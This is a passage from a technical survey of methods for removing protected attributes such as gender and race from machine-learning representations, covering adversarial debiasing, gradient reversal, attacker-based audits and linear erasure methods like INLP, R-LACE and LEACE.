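which has mean 0 and variance 2 for both values of r. The model's output is a function of u − r, so it doesn't depend on r either. (Subtracting each group's average from u gives the same variable without any adversary.)

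The debiased model predicts "yes" when u − r is above −1, which is true for 76% of each group. This satisfies demographic parity but produces many false positives among people with r = 0, because only half of them are true cases. The model also needs r as an input for every prediction, since it can't otherwise correct for r's effect on u.

### Income on the Adult data

For the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the true label in order to enforce equalized odds. Their predictor was a logistic regression whose inputs included sex and family relationship. It has no hidden layer, so the experiment can't test whether the method cleans a representation. They trained it once with the adversary and once without, and published the counts for the 16,281 people in the test set:

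| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women correctly identified | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 |
| High-earning men correctly identified | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |
| Low-earning women predicted to earn more | 120 of 4,831 | 313 of 4,831 |
| Low-earning men predicted to earn more | 697 of 7,604 | 533 of 7,604 |
| Overall accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |

With the adversary, the false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate fell from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. The TPR gap therefore shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

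The gap closed mostly because the model correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men than before. It identified only two more high-earning women. The gap in false positives closed because there were 193 more among women and 164 fewer among men. As a result, accuracy for women dropped from 92.9% to 89.4%, barely above the 89.1% from always predicting a low income.

Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining difference is statistically significant. But the test set includes only 590 high-earning women, so the counts are also compatible with a true TPR gap of five points, and a single training run can't show how much the result varies from run to run.

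The adversary itself has a peculiarity. It first computes

s = σ((1 + |c|) · logit(Ŷ)),

where logit is the inverse of σ and c is a learned number. A large c pushes s toward 0 or 1, depending on whether Ŷ is below or above 50%. The adversary then estimates gender from

w₁s + w₂sY + w₃s(1 − Y) + b.

As printed, this formula has no term for Y alone. When s is 0, the estimate is the same for high and low earners, although women make up 15% of the high earners in the test set and 39% of the low earners. This adversary is therefore not the optimal one that Proposition 3 requires. If s is always 0 or 1, a predictor can completely defeat this adversary only by predicting a high income for equal shares of men and women, which is demographic parity.

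This may be one reason why Zhang and colleagues' models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, which they attribute to local minima. Letting α grow during training helped. They set α = √t at step t and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t, so that the product of the two still shrinks toward zero. Even so, they call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", and warn that the wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

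### Choosing the adversary's examples: Beutel and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues compare their result with the one in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which used gradient reversal with an adversary on a hidden layer of 128 units. Beutel and colleagues never gave their adversary the label as an input, and set the fairness definition by choosing which examples the adversary trained on. Training the adversary only on high earners discourages the encoder from storing gender for high earners, which leads toward equal opportunity. Training it only on low earners does the same for low earners, and training it on both leads toward demographic parity.

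On Adult, the results matched this reasoning. Training the adversary on examples from high earners helped most with the gap among high earners, and likewise for low earners, while a mixture improved all the measures. Using equal numbers of women and men reduced the gaps much more than keeping the dataset's 67% men. It also made results vary less between runs, though accuracy fell further. In most cases, 500 people with a known gender, 1.5% of the training data, were enough to have a clear effect.

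Zhang and colleagues compare their model with the debiased model of Beutel and colleagues. The gap between women's and men's false positive rates is 0.5 points for Zhang's model and 14.7 points for Beutel's. The gap in false negative rates is 1.1 points for Zhang's model and 7.0 points for Beutel's. But Beutel's model has much lower false negative rates, 8% for women and 15% for men.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Beutel and colleagues report only gaps, not the underlying rates. For their model without an adversary, they report gaps of 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 among high earners. The gaps calculated from the rates in Zhang and colleagues' table are 6.8 and 11.8 points. The figures would agree better if that row of the table treated low income as the positive class. The models also differ in architecture and in how their cutoffs for a positive prediction were set,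 so the comparison is weak evidence about whether an adversary works better on the output or on the hidden layer.

### Word analogies

Zhang and colleagues' other experiment uses word embeddings, vectors that represent the meanings of words. One can complete an analogy such as "man is to woman as he is to ?" by computing q = woman + he − man from the embeddings and finding the nearest word. The model outputs q − d(d·q), which removes some or all of q's component along a learned vector d. A linear adversary tries to predict from this output how far the correct answer lies along a gender direction, which Zhang and colleagues derived from ten pairs of male and female words.

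Without the adversary, d was nearly perpendicular to the gender direction, with a dot product of 0.08, which rose to 0.55 when the adversary was added. The removal was still far from complete. If the gender direction has length 1, a vector pointing along it keeps 70% of its gender component (1 − 0.55²).

The published evidence is the model's answers to one analogy, "he is to she as doctor is to ?". Before debiasing, the top four were "nurse", "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". Afterwards they were "nurse", "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist". "Nurse" stayed on top because it is the nearest neighbor of "doctor" in these embeddings. The embeddings never change and the model learns only a transformation of their vectors, so in that respect this experiment belongs with post-hoc removal, even though it uses an adversary.

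### Toolkits and recent tests

Several software packages offer the method. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* supports demographic parity and equalized odds. AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator* applies the method to a pretrained text model. IBM's fairness toolkit AIF360 has a version for tabular data, and the data-analysis program Orange Data Mining uses that version. One task in *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, is to improve on AIF360's version.

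These versions don't always follow the paper's procedure. By default, AIF360 keeps α fixed at 0.1 and applies the √t schedule only if the user asks for it. An older version of AIF360's source code gives the adversary the true label, using the same formula without a separate term for Y. Orange's documentation nevertheless describes the method as focusing on demographic parity measures.

According to Fairlearn's documentation, the predictor may collapse into giving everyone the same answer. In its worked example on Adult, the results depended heavily on tuning. With simple settings, the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 49 points, compared with 17 points for Zhang and colleagues' untreated model. A tuned version with a growing α cut the difference to 12.7 points at 80.1% accuracy, still above the example's early-stopping target of less than 3 points.

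Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested the method on three datasets, using AIF360 and averaging over three random splits. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the demographic parity gap fell from 18.1 points to 4.8 and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.1%, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 9.6 points to 21.8. A model that moves toward demographic parity would produce this pattern, because equal rates of positive predictions in groups with very different incomes usually mean unequal true positive rates.

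On COMPAS, the method roughly halved the parity and TPR gaps for race but widened both for sex. The parity gap for sex rose from 28.4 points to 34.8, and the TPR gap from 22.1 to 26.9.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, found that their adversarial model's results varied widely between runs. Over ten random splits of Adult, its average parity gap was 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5. A penalty on the difference between the two groups' average predictions gave a gap of 1.3 ± 1.0 points and slightly higher accuracy (82.4% against 81.6%), but a larger TPR gap. Liu and colleagues credit the adversarial method to an earlier paper by Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, so their version may lack the projection term.

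To see which groups gain and lose, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, ran Zhang and colleagues' method 20 times on each of 32 tasks, which combined five datasets with different attributes and types of model. The true positive rate of the advantaged group, such as men on Adult, fell significantly in 17 tasks and rose in 4. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 16 and fell in 4. On average, the advantaged group's rate fell from 70.4% to 65.4% and the disadvantaged group's rose from 60.5% to 64.9%. The disadvantaged group thus gained nearly as much as the other lost, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment high-earning women gained almost nothing.

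## A fooled adversary and a successful attacker: Elazar and Goldberg

Elazar and Goldberg tested the encoder's vectors directly, whereas Edwards and Storkey, and later Zhang and colleagues, judged their methods by the model's decisions. After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier to predict the race, gender or age of a tweet's author from the encoder's output. The new classifier did clearly better than chance, even though the original adversary had ended at about 50% accuracy. They point out that another 2018 study of private text representations, by Li, Baldwin and Cohn, had reported only the adversary's accuracy.

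Their encoder is a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet one word at a time and updates a vector of 300 numbers after each. The final vector is the representation x. The main-task classifier and the adversary are both small networks with one hidden layer. For race, they used the 166,000 dialect tweets described earlier, plus 10,000 for development. For gender and age, they used 160,000 training tweets from a collection of tweets by 436 users, whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. They balanced every dataset by main-task label and by protected attribute, so chance accuracy is always 50%.

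### How gradient reversal works

Elazar and Goldberg trained the encoder with a gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. The layer, R, sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. Two rules define it:

R(x) = x in the forward pass

dR/dx = −λI in the backward pass

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the adversarial signal (in Edwards and Storkey's algorithm above, λ was the step size). No ordinary function obeys both rules, but software can apply a different rule in each direction. One training step goes as follows:

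1. The encoder turns a batch of tweets into vectors. The main-task classifier receives them directly and the adversary receives them through R, which changes nothing.
2. The classifier's loss L_main and the adversary's loss L_adv are added together, and ordinary gradient descent lowers the sum.
3. The classifier and the adversary each update their weights to predict better.
4. The adversary's gradient travels back through R, which multiplies it by −λ, and then reaches the encoder.

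With θ for the encoder's weights and η for the step size, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − η(∂L_main/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ).

Suppose the slope of L_main for one weight is 0.5 and the slope of L_adv is 0.2. With λ = 1, the encoder's slope is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the step still improves the main task, but more slowly. With λ = 5, the slope is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the step makes the main task worse.

### The attacker's results

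To test an encoder, Elazar and Goldberg froze it, stored its vectors for all the tweets, and trained an attacker to predict the attribute from the vectors alone. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training tweets and development set, so a larger network or more data can't explain its success. Elazar and Goldberg call this setup the worst case for the attacker, because adversarial training tried to remove the attribute from these same vectors.

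For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% early in training and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, but a new attacker reached 56.0%. On another 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the attacker did even better, at 59.7%. The other combinations of task and attribute showed the same pattern:

| Main task and attribute | Network trained directly on the attribute | Attacker, encoder without adversary | Attacker, encoder with adversary | Main-task accuracy, without and with adversary |
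|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In all four cases the adversary's own accuracy was within four points of 50%. Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage for sentiment and race, but only about a sixth for gender.

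Because real data are rarely so balanced, Elazar and Goldberg also built training sets in which the attribute helps to predict the main task, such as one with 80% men among the positive tweets and 20% among the negative ones. They kept the attacker's data balanced so that it could not infer the attribute from the sentiment. Without an adversary, attackers reached accuracies between 59.7% and 73.8%. For sentiment and race, adding an adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%.

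Elazar and Goldberg also attacked DeepMoji, a ready-made encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Attackers predicted race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than the network that Elazar and Goldberg had trained directly on race.

### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and ensembles of several adversaries with different random starting weights. The table gives the leakage in percentage points on the balanced data:

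| Setting | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 500 to 8,000 units | 6.2 to 8.1 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 4.3 to 10.2 |
| Other values of λ | 6.8 to 10.2 | 4.9 to 7.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Two adversaries | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Three adversaries | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

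At λ = 5, accuracy on sentiment never rose above 50% during training. The same value gave the lowest leakage for age, 3.2 points, but cut main-task accuracy from 72.5% to 69.0%. Using five adversaries was the only change that helped with all three attributes. With ten adversaries, the network no longer learned the main task.

This may be because Elazar and Goldberg add up the adversaries' losses, so five adversaries that agree push the encoder as hard as one adversary with λ = 5. Different starting weights also don't ensure that the adversaries learn different rules. Later work addresses this by deliberately making the adversaries diverse.

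On the unbalanced sentiment data, most of these changes increased leakage. One standard adversary left 10.6 points of leakage, larger ones left 13.8 to 19.4, and two adversaries together left 20.8, not far below the 23.5 points without any adversary. Five adversaries reduced leakage to 8.6 points. Nothing further was gained from deeper adversaries, dropout, resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs, or training the adversary for a while before the encoder began to respond to it.

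The paper gives one figure per setting, each measured on 10,000 development tweets. Sampling error alone is about half a point for each figure, so differences of about a point between settings mean little.

### Where the information remained

An LSTM encoder has two parts, the embeddings (one learned vector per word) and the recurrent layer that combines them. To find out which part leaked, Elazar and Goldberg exchanged parts between an encoder trained without an adversary and one trained with five. Attackers then predicted race with these accuracies:

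| | Embeddings trained without adversary | Embeddings trained with five adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer trained without adversary | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent layer trained with five adversaries | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Replacing the recurrent layer lowered the attacker's accuracy by 5 to 13 points. Replacing the embeddings lowered it by 4.5 points in one case and raised it by 3.3 in the other. The recurrent layer seems to affect the attacker's accuracy more, though the combined parts had not been trained together. The mixed encoders still supported sentiment prediction with 60.9% and 65.4% accuracy.

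The embeddings of rare words also contributed to the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and selected the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. The words in these tweets were significantly rarer than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. They attribute this to rare words getting too few updates during training for the adversary to remove the protected attribute from their embeddings. The comparison doesn't establish this, because words distinctive of a dialect may be rare anyway.

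Overfitting was another possible explanation for the leakage. If the encoder had learned to hide race only in the training tweets, an attacker working on those tweets would have failed. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training data and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder's representations of the training data still contained the attribute.

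### Why an adversary at chance proves little

During training, the adversary predicts the attribute from vectors that keep changing. Ganin and Lempitsky had already noted that the adversary's loss measures the difference between two groups' vectors only if the adversary is optimal for the current encoder. Gradient reversal updates the encoder and adversary at the same time, so the adversary is always fitted to slightly outdated vectors.

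A minimal example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, x = a for one group and x = −a for the other. The adversary has one weight w and estimates the probability of the first group with the sigmoid σ(wx). With λ = 1 and no main task, each training step makes the changes

w ← w + ηka and a ← a − ηkw,

where k = 1 − σ(wa) is positive. For small steps, a² + w² stays constant and the point (a, w) circles around zero. The adversary classifies everyone correctly when a and w have the same sign, and everyone wrongly when they have opposite signs. If both numbers are small, each phase lasts about half the cycle, so the adversary's average accuracy is about 50%. Yet a is zero only at two instants per cycle. If training stops at any other time, a new attacker can learn the sign of a and identify everyone's group.

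In a real encoder with hundreds of dimensions, such swings may partly cancel out, which would look like a steady accuracy near 50%. The attacker doesn't have this problem, because the encoder is frozen and the attacker can train for as long as it needs.

### Whether the leak extends to other people

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, questioned the gender and age results. They repeated the experiments and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, attackers still predicted these authors' gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%, both significantly above chance.

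Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to blogs, hotel reviews, tweets from other collections and other social media posts. Accuracy was mostly between 48% and 53%. The one clear exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. Attackers on encoders trained without an adversary did no better on the new material. They conclude that the attackers had learned correlations specific to one sample of tweets.

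This weakens the evidence on gender and age, but it doesn't show that adversarial training removed either attribute. An attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews only because what it learned doesn't transfer, and someone with labeled reviews could train a new attacker. Barrett and colleagues also didn't retest race, where the attacker had succeeded on 166,000 new tweets.

### Twenty adversaries on language inference

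The same failure appeared with a different kind of unwanted information. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In the SNLI dataset, the hypothesis alone often reveals the answer, since words such as "nobody" usually signal a contradiction. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis is right about 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer.

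Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, trained an encoder against an adversary that predicted the answer from the hypothesis vector. A new classifier trained on the frozen vectors again came close to the 69%. A classifier on vectors from a random, untrained encoder still reached 63.3%, probably because the pretrained word embeddings already contain many of the clues. They kept those embeddings fixed, so adversarial training could not remove the clues from them.

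Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) took up the ensemble idea in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They averaged the adversaries' losses instead of adding them up, so a larger ensemble did not automatically push harder on the encoder, and training worked even with 20 adversaries. Afterwards they trained 20 new linear attackers on the frozen vectors and reported the best one:

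| Adversaries in training | Vector of 256 numbers | Vector of 512 | Vector of 1,024 | Vector of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Larger vectors were harder to debias and benefited from more adversaries. Over ten repetitions, the advantage of five adversaries over one was statistically significant for every size except the smallest. The models also became slightly better at the task itself, with 20 adversaries raising accuracy by 1.6 points on SNLI examples whose labels the hypothesis alone does not reveal.

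These adversaries were linear, however, and training against them protected only against linear attackers. When Stacey and colleagues attacked the 512-number vectors of an encoder trained against five adversaries, a linear attacker reached 44% accuracy, but a small nonlinear network reached 66%, as high as a linear attacker had reached without adversarial training. Training against nonlinear adversaries instead lowered the nonlinear attacker's accuracy only to 60% and raised the linear attacker's to 55%.

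### Dampening and stacking

Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, tried to fix the imbalance between encoder and adversary. Where Edwards and Storkey had sometimes skipped an update because one side was too far ahead, dampening scales the updates gradually, using the quantity

δ = max(0, accuracy − g) / (1 − g),

where g is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group in the batch. If g is 50% and the adversary's accuracy is 80%, δ is 0.6. When δ is near 0, the encoder hardly responds to the adversary, which has time to improve. When δ is near 1, the adversary hardly updates and the encoder does most of the changing.

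Stacking, which Knobbout takes from earlier work by Kenfack and colleagues, repeats the process. Each new encoder trains on the cleaned vectors from the previous one, which stays frozen. Later encoders cannot restore information that an earlier one has destroyed.

Knobbout tested this on 25,000 movie reviews. The encoder had to remove sentiment, and its only other goal was to reconstruct the input. New attackers, trained on data the encoder had not seen, predicted sentiment with 79% to 81% accuracy without removal. Their accuracy was 62% to 69% after ordinary adversarial training, with large differences between runs, and 53% after three stacked rounds with dampening. The result was weaker on handwritten digits, where the task was to hide which images show an 8. A nonlinear attacker still reached 93% accuracy, compared with 90% for always answering "not an 8".

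In the movie experiment, a fixed pretrained sentence encoder turned the reviews into vectors, and the new networks only transformed those vectors. The experiment is therefore a form of post-hoc removal with an adversary, and it does not show that one can train a text encoder adversarially.

### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, also blame unequal learning speeds. They split the encoder's output into one part for the main task and another that absorbs the private information, and discard the second part after training. They train the encoder to maximize the adversary's uncertainty, especially between classes that are easy to confuse, such as similar faces.

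On the face photographs with five lighting directions that Xie and colleagues had used, the reported accuracy for predicting the lighting was 20%, which is chance, while 90% of the people were identified correctly. On Adult, Klein and Nabi report 62% accuracy for predicting the protected attribute, against 65% to 68% for earlier methods. If the attribute is gender, 62% is hard to read as an improvement, because always guessing "man" is right about 67% of the time. An attacker that scores below that level was trained badly, unless the score weights the two groups equally.

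Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, applied gradient reversal to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that they trained to summarize hospital stays. They froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices (LoRA). The protected attribute was the race in the patient's record, with five equally frequent categories, so chance accuracy is 20%. The adversary received the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt.

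After 1,200 steps of adversarial training, new attackers reached 20.3% (linear) and 20.6% (nonlinear) from that vector. This is the best result of its kind on a large model, but there was little to remove, since the same training without the adversary gave 23.0% and 21.9%. After 2,000 steps with the adversary, the figures had risen to 22.7% and 22.8%. Liu and colleagues therefore save several versions during training and choose one by its leakage on validation data.

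Attackers could still predict race from other vectors from the same model. They reached 27% to 33% using the average over all prompt tokens, and a linear attacker still reached 30.8% after an adversary was trained directly on that average. For the last-token vector, deleting principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) after training left attackers at 20.5% and 21.2%. With 2,500 test records, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so this test can't distinguish the two approaches.

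### How to audit a finished encoder

Attackers can prove that an attribute is recoverable but never that it is gone, and a recoverable attribute may still go unused in the main task. Within those limits, these experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and test exactly the vectors that other people or programs will receive. A clean last-token vector says nothing about an average over tokens.
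2. Train new attackers until they stop improving, and ignore the adversary's score. Include linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks of several sizes, each with several random seeds. Choose the strongest on validation data.
3. Measure its accuracy on people who appear in neither the encoder's nor the attacker's training data. If the encoder will process a different kind of text, train attackers on that text as well.
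4. Compare the result with always guessing the larger group, and with the same attackers on an encoder trained without removal.
5. Repeat the test separately for each true label. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows why, using the AUC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (50% is chance). On Adult, five types of attacker scored only 56% to 58% on vectors trained to be independent of the attribute. Among people with the same income label, the best attacker scored 85%.
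6. Report an upper confidence limit, not just the best estimate. The statistical test in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* does this for the demographic parity gap. It computes a confidence interval for the gap on data held back from the attacker's training, and accepts the encoder only if the upper end is below a limit chosen in advance. If the estimated gap is 6 points and the interval runs from 3 to 9, an encoder with a limit of 8 points fails.

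## Linear removal from a fixed encoder: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

Testing cannot prove that an adversarially trained encoder has lost an attribute. Removal can be proved if the developer keeps the encoder fixed and tries only to prevent linear classifiers from predicting the attribute from its vectors. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from the vector x and predicts, for example, "woman" if the score is positive. The score depends on x only through its component along the direction w, so erasing that component makes the classifier give every vector the same score.

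The last layer of most classification networks is linear, so hiding gender from linear classifiers also restricts how the network's own decisions can depend on gender.

Early methods relied on hand-chosen directions. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found the main directions in which word pairs such as "he" and "she" differed and removed those directions from word embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this mostly hid the bias, because much of the information about gender lay elsewhere in the vectors.

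### INLP: find a direction, remove it, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. Its weights are w.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

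Step 2 moves x to the closest point in the null space of w, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. If w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w·x is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so x becomes (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is now 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. After this step, the classifier gives everyone the same score.

The changed vectors no longer vary along w, so the next classifier finds a direction perpendicular to w. For an attribute with two values, n rounds remove n dimensions, and a single matrix can apply all the rounds at once. The developer then retrains only the network's last linear layer on the cleaned vectors.

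Even if gender can't be predicted across the whole dataset, it may still be predictable within one profession, such as nursing. For fair classification, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train each round's classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession, which helps remove gender information within every profession.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings. They labeled words by their position along the line from "he" to "she", and used the 7,500 most male words, the 7,500 most female words and 7,500 neutral ones. Before INLP, a linear classifier told male from female words with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions based on hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%.

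The embeddings remained at least as useful as a measure of word meaning. Their correlation with human judgments of word similarity, measured on the SimLex-999 test, rose from 0.373 to 0.489. But the neighborhoods of words changed less than you would expect from the classifier's accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original gender bias and the bias of its nearest neighbors fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

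From such results, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carry gender. Their later work contradicts this.

### Why INLP removes more than it needs to

Zhang and colleagues show what goes wrong with a toy example in which the vector is (r, u), where r is the protected attribute, 0 or 1, and u is r plus noise with variance 2. A linear classifier can predict r from the first entry alone, so its weights point along (1, 0). INLP sets that entry to zero, leaving (0, u).

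On average, u is still one unit higher when r is 1, so a new classifier predicts r with about 64% accuracy. The next round removes u too, which leaves everyone with the representation (0, 0). It can't be used to predict r or to do the main task.

Removing only the direction (1, 1) would have been enough. Subtracting the component of (r, u) along it leaves ((r − u)/2, (u − r)/2), and u − r does not depend on r. This works because (1, 1) is the direction from one group's average vector, (0, 0), to the other's, (1, 1). INLP did not find this direction because it relies on a classifier's weights, which give the combination of entries that best predicts the attribute. An entry can get zero weight even though it correlates with the attribute.

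Ravfogel and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper on R-LACE that INLP does not generally remove the right direction for linear regression. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the representation x, and c the vector of covariances between the entries of x and the attribute. INLP removes the direction of the best predictor's weights, Σ⁻¹c, but it should remove c.

### R-LACE: a game between a predictor and a projection

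INLP responds to one finished classifier at a time. R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, looks for a projection that works against every linear classifier at once. It treats the problem as a game:

min over w of max over P of Σᵢ loss(Aᵢ, w·Pxᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is person i's attribute, and P is an orthogonal projection that removes k directions. The predictor adjusts w to lower the loss, and the remover adjusts P to raise it.

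Gradient steps on P run into a difficulty, because the projection matrices do not form a convex set. Averaging a projection that erases the first entry with one that erases the second gives a matrix that halves both, which is not a projection. R-LACE therefore allows all such averages during training. They form a set called the Fantope, which consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions kept. (The paper sets the sum to k, which would fit the matrix of removed directions, I − P.)

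Training repeats these steps:

1. Hold P fixed and change w to lower the loss.
2. Hold w fixed and change P to raise the loss.
3. Return P to the Fantope by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1. If they must add up to 2, for example, the eigenvalues 1.3, 0.9 and 0.3 become 1, 0.8 and 0.2.
4. After every 1,000 batches, freeze P, train a new classifier to convergence and record its loss.

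In the end, R-LACE keeps the P that left the new classifier with the highest loss, and rounds it to a true projection.

In the relaxed game, the score w·Px is linear in P, so a convex loss is also convex in P, and maximizing a convex function is hard in general. Ravfogel and colleagues nevertheless describe the game as convex–concave, a type that is usually well behaved. In practice the loss did not converge smoothly, much as gradient reversal can cycle. Step 4 makes the method work despite this by running the attacker test from the previous section inside the training loop. The test works well here because one can train a linear classifier to its optimum.

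R-LACE is thus as adversarial as anything Elazar and Goldberg tried, but it still counts as post-hoc removal because the encoder never changes.

On GloVe, removing a single direction with R-LACE brought linear gender prediction close to 50%. INLP was still above chance after removing 20. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used vectors from a frozen BERT. Linear classifiers predicted gender from these vectors with 99.3% accuracy. One direction removed by R-LACE lowered this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the larger group, while one round of INLP lowered it only to 99.0%. (New classifiers still predicted gender almost perfectly from BERT encoders that had gone through adversarial training.)

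The effect of removing one direction can be seen in photographs. Ravfogel and colleagues shrank pictures of faces to 50 × 50 gray pixels and used the pixel values as the vector. After they removed the "glasses" direction, a linear classifier could no longer distinguish people who wore glasses from people who didn't, because every face now had something like dark glasses. Removing the "smile" direction blurred the area around the mouth.

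### When a linear classifier can only guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one direction is enough. Their central theorem concerns convex losses, for which the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Log-loss and squared error are both convex. If the attribute A is 0 or 1 and both groups contain people, the following statements are equivalent:

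- **Guardedness:** for every convex loss, no linear predictor w·x + b has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.
- **Equal means:** the two groups have the same mean vector, m₀ = m₁.
- **Zero covariance:** every entry of x has zero covariance with A.

The proof has three steps.

*Equal means and zero covariance are the same condition.* Let p be the share of people with A = 1. The mean of x over everyone is μ = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, and the mean of xA is pm₁. The covariance is therefore

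c = pm₁ − pμ = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀),

which is zero exactly when m₁ = m₀.

*Equal means imply guardedness.* Any linear predictor gives group a an average score of w·mₐ + b. Everyone in the group has the same label and the loss is convex in the score, so the group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. If the means are equal, both groups have the same average score s. The predictor's total loss is then at least that of a constant predictor that gives everyone the score s.

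*Guardedness implies zero covariance.* If guardedness holds for all convex losses, it holds for log-loss, where the best constant guess gives everyone the probability p. At this guess, w = 0, and the gradient of the average log-loss with respect to w is the mean of (p − A)x, which equals pμ − pm₁ = −c. If c were not zero, a small step of w in the direction c would give a linear predictor with a lower loss than the constant guess. This would contradict guardedness, so c must be zero.

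The theorem also holds for attributes with more than two values, and it gives a simple test for any removal method of the form x′ = Px + b. The covariance of x′ with A is Pc, so the method guards the attribute exactly when Pc = 0. This requires removing only the direction c for two groups, and at most k − 1 directions for k groups.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference by removing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's vectors. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for the 18 categories. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always choosing the most common one.

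Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already tried removing only the difference between the group means with a perpendicular projection. By the theorem, this single projection gives complete linear protection. On word embeddings, it protected the attribute linearly about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbors less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations, such as those between men's names and careers.

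### Average scores and actual decisions

The theorem is about loss, and a constant guess with the lowest loss need not have the highest accuracy. Suppose x is a single number with these invented values:

| | x = −9 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Women | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

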